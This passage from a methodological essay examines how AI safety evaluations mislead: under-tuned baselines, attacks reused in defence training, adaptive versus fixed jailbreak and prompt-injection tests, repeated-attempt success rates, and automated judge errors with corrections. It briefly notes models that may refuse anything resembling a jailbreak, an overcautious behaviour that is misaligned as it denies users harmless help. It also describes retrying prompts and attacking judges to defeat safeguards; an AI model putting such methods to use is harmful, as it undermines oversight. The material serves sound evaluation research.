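These differences distort results most when the two arms of a study use different configurations. A team that copied its baseline of 85% from another paper and measured 71% with its own code would report a 14-point improvement even if the intervention did nothing. If both arms use the same configuration, much of the difference cancels out. Some may remain, because an intervention can work better in one configuration than in another, and the team can still choose to report the one where it works best.

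### Weak baselines

A comparison can exaggerate a new method's advantage if the older method is poorly tuned, even when the new method's score is accurate. Suppose a new defence has a true attack success rate of 12%. An older defence has a rate of 20% with its published settings, but would reach 14% if someone tuned it to the model under test. The new defence appears to be 8 percentage points better, but its advantage over the tuned older defence is only 2 points.

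Researchers can easily under-tune a baseline by accident, because they know their own method well and keep adjusting it when it fails, but have less reason to fix a competing one. In *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning*, Leech, Vazquez and colleagues (2024) distinguish between choosing a weak baseline and under-tuning a strong one, and consider only the under-tuning plausibly accidental. They say that researchers should tune both methods by a "similar amount", but admit that this is hard to define. One option is to try the same number of configurations for each method, with the same prompts. If scores vary by similar amounts across each method's configurations, selection inflates both winning scores about equally, and most of the bias cancels out of the comparison. If the team reports the best of ten versions of its own method against one version of the baseline, all of the selection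 bias remains.

Researchers can also under-tune how they run a baseline model after training. Leech and colleagues give the example of the Gemini launch, when Google compared a Gemini score based on a majority vote over 32 answers with a GPT-4 Turbo score from ordinary step-by-step prompting. Beyer and colleagues describe the same problem in papers on attacks, where new attacks often look efficient beside GCG because researchers run GCG with its default number of steps, although it can do well with far fewer.

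A weak baseline can even change which method appears better. *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (2022) repeated a comparison of optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's weights during training. Which optimizer seemed better depended heavily on the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment.

### How common these practices are

Leech and colleagues catalogue 44 questionable practices that fall short of fraud. Most involve contamination (letting information from the test set influence the model), cherry-picking or misreporting. They list ten forms of cherry-picking and judge that five could plausibly happen by accident, including choosing the best prompting strategy after seeing the results. They classify choosing a favourable subset of a benchmark as deliberate, which seems too harsh for cases like the hacking prompts above, where the team had a sincere reason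 for its choice.

The catalogue shows that these practices can inflate results, but Leech and colleagues don't say how often this happens. They explicitly don't claim that most reported performance is spurious.

Psychology has better evidence on how common these practices are. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) cites a survey by John and colleagues of more than 2,000 psychologists, in which 67% admitted to selective reporting and 54% to presenting a hypothesis they formed after seeing the results as if they had formed it beforehand. It says such a survey would be easy to run in machine learning, but no one appears to have published one. The closest is the survey in *Diagnostic Foundation for Evaluating LLMs' Research Integrity as Co-Scientists* (2026), which asked 47 volunteers from AI, physics and medicine to describe up to three kinds of misconduct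 or questionable practice that they had seen or suspected. The answers helped build a test for language models, but they can't be used to estimate how common the practices are because the question asked for examples.

The psychologists' percentages are not reliable estimates for AI safety research. Safety researchers often share code and standard test sets, which makes some selective choices easier to detect, but they also have more settings to adjust and can rerun an experiment in an afternoon.

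### Exploration and confirmation

Reading the responses is still useful, because it is often how a team discovers that a filter misses requests in other languages or that a judge misclassifies long refusals as harmful answers. This exploration produces hypotheses. A confirmatory analysis tests a hypothesis on data that was not used to form it, with a method fixed in advance, ideally in a preregistration. An exploratory result becomes misleading when a paper reports its p-value and confidence interval as if the analysis had been confirmatory.

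The line between confirmatory and exploratory analysis can be hard to draw. Gringras set out to study scaffolds, software that organises several calls to a model into one system. He found that one design, map-reduce, lowered measured safety by 7.3 points, and noticed that it usually removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions when it split up a task. He then ran an experiment that asked the same questions with and without answer options, and measured safety differed by about 5 to 20 points on three safety benchmarks. In an earlier post, he called this a preregistered confirmatory experiment, but the October 2026 version of the paper classes it as exploratory, although he had fixed the design before collecting the data. The paper also attributes the gap to the whole measurement procedure, because the two formats needed different scoring methods.

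### Reporting every reasonable analysis

When several analyses are equally defensible, a team can report them all. In a multiverse analysis, which Steegen and colleagues introduced in psychology, researchers list the reasonable options for each decision, run every combination and report the whole distribution of results. The number of combinations grows quickly. *Understanding and Supporting Debugging Workflows in Multiverse Analysis* (2022) gives the example of five decisions with four options each, which make 1,024 analyses. In a safety evaluation, a team can reuse saved responses to apply another judge or drop some prompts, but changing the system prompt means running the attacks again, and changing the training recipe means training another model.

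Gringras used a similar method, the specification curve, which shows how an effect varies across combinations of analysis choices. His main curve combined three selections of benchmarks, three selections of models and two ways of handling answers that the software couldn't read, making 18 analyses. The harm from map-reduce was significant in all 18.

Another scaffold, in which a second copy of the model criticises the first copy's answer, gave a much less stable result. The main analysis showed a small but significant fall in safety of 0.8 points. In a wider exploratory set of 384 analyses, which used five models instead of six, 74% showed a significant improvement. A paper that reported only one of these analyses could have shown either a significant fall or a significant improvement.

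A single analysis choice could also reverse a result. On the multiple-choice tests, a third scaffold lowered the measured safety of Google's Gemini 3 Pro by 1.6 points if Gringras counted unreadable answers as unsafe, but raised it by 0.6 points if those answers were excluded. Scoring refusals with a keyword rule instead of a language model would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings.

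However, the 18 analyses in the multiverse used overlapping data, so they aren't independent confirmations, and an unlucky draw of prompts would affect all of them. The share of significant results also depends on which options the researcher includes, and adding several poor judges could change that share without providing new evidence. *Approximation and Progressive Display of Multiverse Analyses* (2023) notes that analysts may revise their list of reasonable options after seeing the results, which reintroduces selection.

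A multiverse analysis also can't reveal a mistake that none of its options corrects. In one of Gringras's side experiments, the software that extracted multiple-choice answers counted the pronoun "I" as an answer option, which inflated the gap between two agent frameworks from 15 points to 48. The specification curve didn't show the error, and Gringras found it by reading the models' raw answers.

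## Testing defences against a limited set of attacks

An evaluation that tests only a few kinds of attack can overstate how well a defence works, even if the team fixed its analysis plan in advance and used thousands of harmful requests. The requests and the attacks are separate samples. Adding requests makes the estimated success rate of each tested attack more precise, but gives no information about untested attacks.

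Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, ran 19 published attacks on 100 harmful requests. Against OpenAI's GPT-4o, four of the attacks never succeeded, while the strongest succeeded on 98 requests. The number of attempts per request varied from 5 to 80 by kind of attack, so the comparison isn't entirely even. But one of the four attacks that never succeeded had 36 attempts per request, the same as the strongest attack.

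### Average success and the strongest attack

The average success rate of the 19 attacks against GPT-4o was about 31%. Someone who picked one of the 19 at random could expect to succeed at that rate. The average could also describe people who copy attacks from the internet without knowing which ones work, if they use them in roughly equal proportions. It is of little use for estimating how often an attacker who knows which attack is strongest would succeed.

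An average attack success rate also depends on which attacks it includes. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports an average success rate of 68.3% for eight attacks on three models under one scoring procedure. Including requests sent without any attack lowers the average for the same models to 62.1%. Adding outdated attacks to an evaluation of a defence could lower the average in the same way.

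Most attacks have adjustable settings, so a single named attack usually covers many variants. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran two attacks with many settings on 100 harmful requests. They compared the average success rate, the rate for the best setting, and the share of requests on which at least one setting succeeded.

| Attack and model | Settings | Average | Best setting | At least one setting |
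|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 9 | 39.7% | 69% | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 9 | 51.6% | 75% | 93% |
| Bijection learning, Mistral-7B | 36 | 15.9% | 81% | 100% |
| Bijection learning, Llama-3.1-8B | 36 | 2.7% | 17% | 43% |

The best setting shows what an attacker could achieve by using that setting for every request. The last column describes an attacker who tries every setting, and it is higher partly because that attacker gets more attempts. A defence paper that tests only one default setting measures none of these three quantities.

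Security researchers usually care about how a defence performs in the worst case. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) defines the worst case as facing the strongest possible attacker, who adapts the attack to the defence and has no artificial limit on computing power. An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the particular defence under test.

No finite test can directly measure the worst case. Apart from noise and judging errors, the highest attack success rate in a test is a lower limit on the worst-case rate. Noise tends to inflate the highest of several measured rates, but even an inflated rate may be far below what an untested attack could achieve. No number of failed attacks can therefore prove a claim of worst-case robustness, although one successful attack can refute it.

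### Attacks that helped to build the defence

Developers often build a defence by collecting known attacks and training the model to resist them. If they then test it on the same attacks or close relatives, the measured gain will exceed the gain against new ones. Suppose a defence lowers the success rate from 60% to 5% for attacks like those in its training, but only from 60% to 50% for other kinds. If eight of the ten test attacks resemble the training attacks, the measured fall will be

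0.8 × 55 + 0.2 × 10 = 46 points

The fall against a new kind of attack is only 10 points.

An early example is R2D2, a 2024 model whose developers trained it to resist the automated attack GCG. According to Beyer and colleagues, R2D2 also held up fairly well against other attacks with the same objective as GCG, but remained vulnerable to PAIR, which works differently. They call the general problem data leakage, because the developers train the defence knowing what the test attacks will try to achieve. R2D2 is far behind current models, so it shows how the problem can arise but isn't evidence of how often it occurs today.

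Keeping some requests back for a final test doesn't show how well a defence works against other attacks. Luo and Han chose combinations of defences partly by how well they stopped five attacks. They then tested their recommended combinations on two newer models, using 200 mostly new requests. The combination they recommend for security reduced attack success by 97% in the first round, and by 100% and 96% on the newer models. This is good evidence that the first result didn't depend on a lucky choice of requests or on the older models, but both rounds used the same five attacks.

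Luo and Han acknowledge that they selected these attacks for their success against undefended models, and so may have missed attacks that target specific defences. They argue that the alternatives are worse, because choosing attacks to beat particular defences could look like cherry-picking, and running every attack against every defence would take too many resources.

*Blind, Not Weak* (2026), a study of defences for models that accept images, has a similar gap. It compares results on the original requests with results on new ones in 32 cases and finds no significant difference after correcting for multiple tests. However, it used the same eleven attacks for both sets of requests and ran its four adaptive attackers only on the original ones.

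Keeping the test secret helps somewhat. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) withholds its attacks because developers can train models on public prompts. But the attacks came from published papers and other existing sources, so a developer could still have trained on the same kinds of attack. Three of the eight models tested gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to plain harmful requests. One possible explanation in the paper is that these models refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, whatever it asks for. A model like that would score well on familiar attacks without being any safer against unfamiliar ones, and it might refuse harmless requests written in a similar style.

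*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows how large the difference can be. It covers attacks in which someone plants instructions in material that the model reads for a user, such as an email. Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 to resist such attacks, using examples from its own automated attacks, and then tested it on 1,799 prompts containing attacks optimised against Gemini 2.0. The attacks succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. If the prompts are independent, the standard error of the 18% figure is below 1 percentage point.

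They also let three automated attacks adapt to each model. One set of tests used an email tool that the training had covered, and another used a calendar tool that it had not.

| Tool | Success rate | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Average of three attacks | 80.3% | 32.9% | 47 points |
| Email | Strongest attack | 99.8% | 53.6% | 46 points |
| Calendar | Average of three attacks | 98.5% | 51.4% | 47 points |
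| Calendar | Strongest attack | 100% | 94.6% | 5 points |

For the calendar tool, judging by the average, the training seems to have stopped nearly half of the attacks, but it made almost no difference against the strongest one. Shi and colleagues write that without the adaptive tests, they would have concluded that Gemini 2.5 was more robust than it is.

The rise from 18% to 94.6% combines the effect of adaptation with other differences between the tests. The fixed test covered many attack texts and five other tools, while the adaptive results are for the best text each attack found. The training had also left out those five tools, so familiarity with them can't explain the low figure in the fixed test.

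Adaptive tests can also miss the worst case. In an earlier experiment with eight defences and three attacks on Gemini 2.0, the adaptive version of an attack did at least as well as the ordinary version in only 16 of 24 combinations. Shi and colleagues suspect that in the other eight combinations, the defended model gave the attack's search poor feedback but was not robust. A team that runs only an adaptive attack could therefore conclude that a defence works when the search has simply failed.

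Adaptive attacks do not always defeat a defence. When Shi and colleagues combined the training with a warning in the prompt, the success rate of the strongest calendar attack fell from 94.6% to 6.2%.

### What "no successful attack" shows

If no attack succeeds in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the true success rate is the value of p at which a clean result would have a probability of only 5%:

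(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If an attack fails on all 100 requests tested, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its success rate is about 3%. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval would be 3.6%. These bounds apply only to the same attack on similar requests.

For a claim about untested attacks, the relevant sample size is the number of attack strategies tested. Suppose that 2% of all strategies defeat a defence, and that these succeed on almost every request. A team that tests 20 strategies chosen at random has about a 67% chance (0.98^20) of missing all the successful ones and reporting that no attack succeeded. The team would need to test 149 strategies to have a 95% chance of finding at least one that works.

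If the team tries each of its 20 strategies on 100 requests and every attack fails, it will have 2,000 failures to report. With n = 2,000, the formula gives an upper bound of 0.15%, but this treats the results as independent. For the share of strategies that defeat the defence, n is 20 and the upper bound is 14%.

Similar requests cause the same problem. If 100 requests fall into ten groups and the model responds the same way to every request in a group, a test with no failures puts the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate at 26% instead of 3%.

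Even the 14% figure holds only if the team drew its strategies at random. But teams mostly test published attacks, which the defence's developers may have known about. Real attackers don't choose at random either, since they keep looking until they find an attack that works.

### The evidential ceiling

An upper bound gives the success rates compatible with a clean result, but not how much the result should change someone's mind. Kaur addresses this with the evidential ceiling, the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds between elevated and acceptable risk within a given testing budget.

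Suppose that the model produces harmful responses at rate p if the risk is elevated and at rate rp if it is acceptable, where r is less than 1. The probability of no harmful responses to n independent prompts is (1 − p)^n in the first case and (1 − rp)^n in the second. By Bayes' rule, a clean result multiplies the odds of elevated risk by the ratio of the two:

Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]^n ≈ e^(−np(1 − r))

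A clean result is the strongest evidence for acceptable risk that the test can provide, so Λ at the largest feasible n is the limit on how strong that evidence can be. The next table shows how a clean result on 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, changes the odds for someone who starts with even odds. The table uses r = 0.5, so the acceptable rate is half the elevated one.

| Elevated harm rate | Λ | Probability of elevated risk after a clean result | Prompts needed to cut the odds tenfold |
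|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 | 7% | 458 |
| 0.1% | 0.77 | 44% | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 0.97 | 49% | 46,049 |

A clean result on AdvBench is strong evidence about harms that would occur once in 100 prompts and almost no evidence about harms that would occur once in 10,000. Solving the approximation for p gives the lowest rate at which a test of n prompts can reduce the odds to a fraction τ of their earlier value:

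p ≈ −ln τ / (n(1 − r))

With 100,000 prompts, even halving the odds requires an elevated rate of at least 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur concludes that developers need other kinds of evidence for rarer harms, but doesn't claim to know which harms are that rare. The choice of τ depends on the stakes. If someone starts with even odds and considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, τ is 0.01. Reaching that threshold requires 915 prompts at a rate of 1% and about 92,000 at 0.01%.

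Kaur then compares these requirements with the sizes of eight widely used test suites, which range from 250 to 2,100 prompts. If a model's true harm rate is 1%, a suite needs at least 299 prompts to keep the chance of finding no harmful responses below 5%, and seven of the eight are large enough. If the rate is 0.1%, it needs 2,995, more than any of the eight contains. At that rate, a model would give no harmful responses on AdvBench 59% of the time.

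The audit assesses the suites' sample sizes, not their quality. Kaur assumes the harm rates. Two of the suites, XSTest and the multiple-choice test SafetyBench, don't measure responses to attacks.

The calculation also depends on the trials being independent, so near-duplicate prompts make the real ceiling lower than the formula suggests. Kaur counts a whole adaptive red-teaming campaign as one trial, so p and rp become the chances that a campaign succeeds against an unsafe model and an acceptable one, respectively. If these are 90% and 10%, a single failed campaign divides the odds of elevated risk by nine. If they are 90% and 85%, it divides them by only 1.5, because campaigns usually succeed against both kinds of model. A high attack success rate is therefore not enough to make a failed attack informative. A developer can estimate p by running the same campaign against a model known to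 be unsafe, but Kaur notes that almost no laboratory reports the result.

The ceiling that a clean result puts on the harm rate applies only to the kind of prompts in the test, unless we assume something that links those prompts to real use. Kaur found that prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench resembled one another at least three times as closely as they resembled real users' queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how much the benchmark prompts differ from real attacks.

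### Why luck can't explain the largest gaps

Nasr and colleagues retested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks and found attack success rates above 90% for most of them. The original evaluations of most of these defences had reported rates near zero.

The winner's curse can't produce a gap of that size. If an attack's true success rate is 90% against each of 1,000 useless defences, and researchers test each defence on 100 separate requests, the standard error is 3 points. The attack would still succeed on about 80% of requests against the defence that looked best by chance, which is far above zero.

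More likely, the original tests were roughly right about the attacks they used. The attackers in the retest had different knowledge and resources, so the two success rates measure different quantities, or estimands in the terms of Chouldechova and colleagues. Repeating the original tests with ten times as many requests would probably give rates near zero again. Treating those rates as evidence of worst-case robustness would be a problem of validity.

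Selection can still contribute. If researchers discard defences until one stops the standard attacks, they will tend to pick one that works especially well against those attacks. Its advantage is real but narrow, like that of the automated researchers' method that worked on only one prompt-injection benchmark. Testing on new requests wouldn't expose this weakness, and correcting for random noise wouldn't remove it. The retest may also exaggerate the typical gap if the researchers who ran it chose defences they expected to break. In addition, an adaptive attacker usually gets many more attempts at each request than a fixed test allows.

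## Repeated attempts and judge errors in attack success rates

An attacker whose first attempt fails can usually send the same request again, so an attack success rate depends on how many attempts a study allows. If each attempt at a request succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A request that draws out a harmful response 1% of the time has a 98% chance of doing so at least once in 392 attempts. Some studies report the success rate of single attempts, while others report the share of requests on which at least one of k attempts succeeded. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the literature and found that papers often define the attack success rate ambiguously and that the published code often leaves out the calculation.

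### One response against 392

One of the comparisons they examine comes from Huang and colleagues, who introduced an attack called Generation Exploitation. It leaves the harmful request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model chooses its words. Against the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, it had a success rate of 89%, compared with 31% for GCG. But Generation Exploitation drew eight responses under each of 49 settings, 392 per request, and counted the one that looked most harmful. GCG optimised its attack text for 500 steps and then drew a single response.

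Both numbers can be accurate, but they estimate different quantities, so the 58-point gap doesn't show which attack is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer comparison would count GCG as successful if any of 392 texts from its 500 steps succeeded.

They also tested how much of Generation Exploitation's success came from the settings and how much from the number of attempts. They used the same 100 harmful prompts with two sizes of Llama 2, and drew 49 responses under each of the 49 settings. The success rate of single attempts stayed near 20% under all but the highest temperatures. The share of prompts on which at least one of 49 attempts succeeded rose with the temperature.

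These results are compatible because the average single-attempt rate doesn't show how success varies between prompts. Suppose one model always complies with 20 of 100 requests and never with the other 80, while another complies with every request 20% of the time. Both have a single-attempt rate of 20%. With 49 attempts, the first model's rate is still 20%, but the second model's is almost 100%. In the experiment, higher temperatures made many prompts less likely to succeed on a single attempt, but gave prompts that previously had almost no chance of success a small one, which is often enough for at least one success in 49 attempts.

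The number of attempts also affects how effective a safety intervention appears. An intervention that lowers the success rate of each attempt from 20% to 2% on every request prevents 90% of successful attacks when the attacker tries once. But if the attacker tries each request 100 times, it lowers the chance of at least one success only from nearly 100% to 87%.

Any-of-k success is a sensible measure if attackers can retry easily and recognise a harmful answer. It becomes misleading when a study credits an attack with successes that repetition alone would have achieved. Chouldechova and colleagues tested repetition alone on Llama 2 7B, using 160 prompts from a large study of jailbreaks. When they tried each unmodified prompt 50 times at a temperature of 2, at least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the prompts. The best of the 17 attacks in the original study had a reported success rate of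 88%, and many of the others were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that some elaborate attacks succeed less often than repeating the unmodified prompt.

Beyer and colleagues add that the value of repetition depends on the attacker's costs and on the defences. A provider may notice hundreds of nearly identical requests, so an attack that needs only one or two attempts could be more useful even if its any-of-k rate is lower.

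### False successes add up

Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses as harmful, and its errors are independent. If an attack makes 100 attempts at a request and every response is harmless, the judge has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of them. The next table gives the chance of a false success for other error rates and numbers of attempts.

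| Harmless responses wrongly flagged | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 100 attempts | 392 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 32% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 39% | 63% | 98% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 92% | 99% | nearly 100% |

An error rate that hardly matters for a single attempt can therefore make an ineffective attack look highly effective over many attempts. Some of the 83% in the repetition test could also be false successes, since each prompt had 50 chances to produce one.

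Judge errors inflate the success rate most when they are independent across attempts. If the judge instead always wrongly marks responses to the same 1% of requests as successes and makes no errors on the others, 100 attempts per request produce false successes on only 1% of requests. Real judges probably fall between these two cases, because some topics are harder to judge but the wording of each response also matters.

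When the same judge picks the most harmful-looking response and decides whether it counts as a success, the judge's mistakes affect which response it scores. This is another form of the winner's curse. Having a second judge score the chosen response can help. If both judges wrongly flag 1% of harmless responses and their errors are independent, the chance of a false success after 100 attempts falls from 63% to about 1%. If the second judge repeats half of the first judge's mistakes, the chance is still about 32%.

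In their experiment on 100 prompts, Chouldechova and colleagues first let the judge both select and score the responses, then used a separate scoring model to select them. The separate scorer lowered the any-of-49 success rate only modestly, perhaps because most of the successes were real. But the two models may well share many of their mistakes, because Huang and colleagues had trained the scorer in the same way as the judge, on different examples from the same source. The experiment therefore shows that separating these two models made little difference, not that selection by the scoring judge is harmless.

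Beyer and colleagues recommend that researchers account for the judge's false positives when they test whether a many-attempt attack works, and that they check flagged responses by hand. The checking is manageable. With 100 requests, 100 attempts at each and a 1% false positive rate, a useless attack would produce about 100 flagged responses out of 10,000. Reading these would remove the false successes, except any that the human readers also misjudge, but it wouldn't find harmful responses that the judge missed.

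False successes make attacks look stronger and usually make defences look weaker. Suppose that with 100 attempts per request, a defence truly lowers the share of requests with a harmful response from 50% to 20%. If the judge catches every real success but also wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, the measured rates will be about 82% and 71%, so the 30-point improvement will look like 11 points.

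### An improvement produced by the judge

A judge can also make a useless defence look effective. Two numbers describe its errors: sensitivity, the share of harmful responses that it flags, and the false-positive rate, the share of harmless responses that it flags. With one attempt per request and a true success rate of α, Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected measured rate as

measured rate = sensitivity × α + false-positive rate × (1 − α)

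Suppose the true attack success rate is 30% with and without an intervention, and the judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless responses in both arms. The judge catches 90% of the untreated model's harmful responses. The intervention makes the model surround its answers with warnings, which mislead the judge, so the judge catches only 70% of the treated model's harmful responses. The measured rate is 0.9 × 30 + 0.05 × 70 = 30.5% without the intervention and 0.7 × 30 + 0.05 × 70 = 24.5% with it. The intervention appears to lower attack success by 6 points, although it has only changed the style of the harmful answers.

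With 100 separate prompts per arm, few teams would find this difference significant, but with 10,000 almost every team would.

Other combinations of errors have different effects. In all these cases, the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5% on the untreated model.

| True success rate | Judge on the treated model | Measured rate | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% to 25% | Same errors | 30.5% to 26.3% | Fall of 4.3 points |
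| 30% to 30% | Sensitivity drops to 70% | 30.5% to 24.5% | Fall of 6 points |
| 30% to 25% | Sensitivity drops to 70% | 30.5% to 21.3% | Fall of 9.3 points |
| 30% to 25% | False-positive rate rises to 12% | 30.5% to 31.5% | Rise of 1 point |

If the judge makes the same errors in both arms, it slightly understates the effect. It can create a false effect only if its errors differ between the arms, which is likely because a safety intervention is meant to change how the model responds.

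Several examples suggest that a judge's error rate can depend on the model being tested. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed that two kinds of judge often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for a harmful answer, a mistake that was rare with other models. In another of their tests, a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%, so Haiku looked safer under the first judge and Sonnet under the second. Beyer and colleagues cite Hughes and colleagues' finding that judges raise more false alarms on models trained with circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts the model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful text, so an uncorrected test would make that defence look worse than it is.

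Judge errors can also differ between attacks. Some attacks append strings of nonsense to the request, and Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that these may lead a model to produce confused text that judges mistake for compliance. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) argues that it is unclear whether new attacks really succeed more often or are just better at exploiting judges. It also cites a study in which attacks on the judges themselves could make them classify every harmful output as safe, which would make a defence look perfect.

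### Five million responses and two judges

In the largest comparison of judges in this literature, Beyer and colleagues ran ten attacks against 25 models with 300 harmful prompts. Two widely used judges labelled all 5,269,564 responses. They were the classifier from the HarmBench test suite (a fine-tuned Llama 2 13B) and the StrongREJECT judge (based on Gemma 2B).

The StrongREJECT judge consistently gave lower success rates, as Beyer and colleagues expected from its stricter definition of harm. The gap between the judges varied, reaching 25 percentage points for some attacks and 24 points for some models, so it does not simply cancel out in comparisons. It also differed among four models derived from Mistral 7B, two of which had been through safety training that the other two lacked. The choice of judge can therefore change the measured effect of a defence.

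Nobody labelled the responses by hand, so the comparison doesn't show which judge was more accurate. Part of the gap may come from the judges' different definitions of success rather than from error. The study also counted a request as broken if any attempt succeeded, which magnifies small disagreements. Over 250 attempts, randomly flagging an extra 0.1% of responses could alone create a gap of more than 20 points.

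Replacing the automated judge's labels with human labels reduced o1's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 8.6 points (p ≈ 0.004) to 2 points (p ≈ 0.38). The judge underestimated o1 by 4.5 points and Claude by 11.1, so the difference between these errors accounts for about 6.6 of the 8.6 points.

These errors are not unusually large. If the judge caught every harmful response, it must have wrongly flagged about 5% of o1's safe responses and 12% of Claude's. Someone who checked the judge on a mixture of both models' responses would have found a false-positive rate of about 9% and might have considered that acceptable.

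The human labels show that the automated judge's small p-value was poor evidence that o1 is safer. The 95% interval for the difference between the two models runs from about −2.5 to 6.5 points, so o1 could still be noticeably safer.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

If a judge's error rates are known, researchers can reverse their effect. The method, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests, solves the formula for the measured rate:

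corrected rate = (measured rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Medical papers usually write this in terms of specificity, which is 1 minus the false-positive rate. For the useless intervention above, the corrected rate is (30.5 − 5) / 0.85 = 30% in the untreated arm and (24.5 − 5) / 0.65 = 30% in the treated arm, so the apparent improvement disappears.

This correction works only with separate error rates for each arm, and using the wrong rates can be worse than not correcting at all. Suppose the team pools the responses from both arms and estimates an average sensitivity of 80%. The corrected rates are then 34% and 26%, and the false improvement grows from 6 points to 8. Using the untreated model's error rates for both arms would also increase the false improvement, to about 7 points.

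To estimate the error rates, researchers need a calibration set, a sample of responses that both people and the judge have labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to include the uncertainty from this sample. If n is the number of test responses, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of harmful and harmless responses in the calibration set, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

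[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − α)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + α² s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)²

where p is the measured rate, α the corrected rate, s the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate. The first term is the ordinary sampling error, and the other two come from the calibration set. Dividing by (s − f)² increases all three, and the correction becomes useless when the judge is no better than chance, because s and f are then equal.

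Each arm has its own prompts and its own calibration set, which is half harmful and half harmless. For the useless intervention, the difference between the arms has the following standard errors, in percentage points.

| Prompts per arm | No correction | Corrected, 100 human labels per arm | Corrected, 1,000 human labels per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.3 | 10.1 | 8.7 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 3.2 |
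| 10,000 | 0.6 | 5.4 | 1.9 |

With 10,000 prompts and 100 human labels per arm, almost all of the remaining uncertainty comes from the calibration set. The uncorrected estimate looks far more precise, but it is biased. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with 90% sensitivity and a 30% false-positive rate. The uncorrected 95% intervals almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values of that rate, while the corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time.

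Calibrating the treated arm can be difficult when the intervention works. If only 5% of responses are harmful, a team would have to label about 1,000 random responses to find 50 harmful ones. It can't save effort by reading only the responses the judge flagged, because these exclude the harmful ones the judge missed.

Lee and colleagues assume that the judge's error rates on harmful and on harmless responses are the same in the calibration set as in the test. They acknowledge that differences in length, style or type of prompt could break this assumption, and suggest estimating error rates separately for groups such as short and long responses. It clearly makes sense to do the same for each arm of a safety study. A study may also need separate error rates for each attack if its attacks produce different kinds of response.

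Arawjo recommends a different correction, prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form, people label a random sample of the responses in each arm, and the researcher adds the average difference between the human and judge labels to the judge's overall rate. Lee and colleagues object that this method becomes biased if the true success rate in the calibration set differs from the rate in the test. This bias can arise when the calibration data come from an older study, but a random sample from each arm avoids it.

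Arawjo advises at least 30 human labels per condition, which may be enough for large effects. But with the error rates of the useless intervention, 30 labels per arm would add an error of about 8 points to the difference under the simplest form of the method. Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 examples by hand for each new attack or defence. With 100 per arm, the added error would still be more than 4 points. That is enough labels to reveal a judge that fails badly, but too few to measure a small improvement.

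An automated judge can agree well with people and still lead to wrong conclusions, so the agreement figures that researchers often report aren't enough to justify using one. In one of Arawjo's simulations, the judge had a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (a measure of agreement that allows for chance, where 1 is perfect), which many researchers would call almost perfect. Tests on its uncorrected labels still produced false positives about 37% of the time instead of 5%. In another example, with synthetic data, an instruction to write plainly improved the answers, but a judge that preferred long answers completely hid the improvement. A correction using 15 human labels per condition recovered it.

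A team that has to pay for human labels could use them to measure the success rate directly, without a judge. Lee and colleagues calculate when adding the judge improves the estimate, assuming that it can label unlimited responses for free. If its sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 85% even in the most favourable case, a true rate of 50%. By the same formula, both must be at least about 93% at a true rate of 10% and 96% at 5%. Automated judges therefore have to become more accurate as models become safer, or they offer no advantage over human labels alone.

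The correction is hardest to use with any-of-k success rates, because it requires the judge's error rates for a whole request, not a single response. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses has a false-positive rate of 63% over 100 attempts. Even if the judge never misses a real success, the correction divides by 0.37, which multiplies the sampling error by about 2.7.

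## Correcting an estimate after selection

Even with a perfect judge, an estimate selected for being large is probably too large. Statisticians have several ways to correct it afterwards, all of which require information beyond the estimate itself, such as the usual size of similar effects, the threshold the result had to pass, or the scores of the candidates that weren't selected.

### Shrinking a single estimate

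Shrinkage moves a noisy estimate towards a typical value, and it moves noisier estimates further. In the running example, the true fall is 5 points and the standard error is 6.3, and significant falls average about 15 points. Suppose a reader comes across one of these 15-point falls. Before seeing it, the reader expected the effects of such interventions to average zero with a standard deviation of 5 points. Statisticians call this expectation a prior. If effects and errors are both normally distributed, Bayes' rule gives

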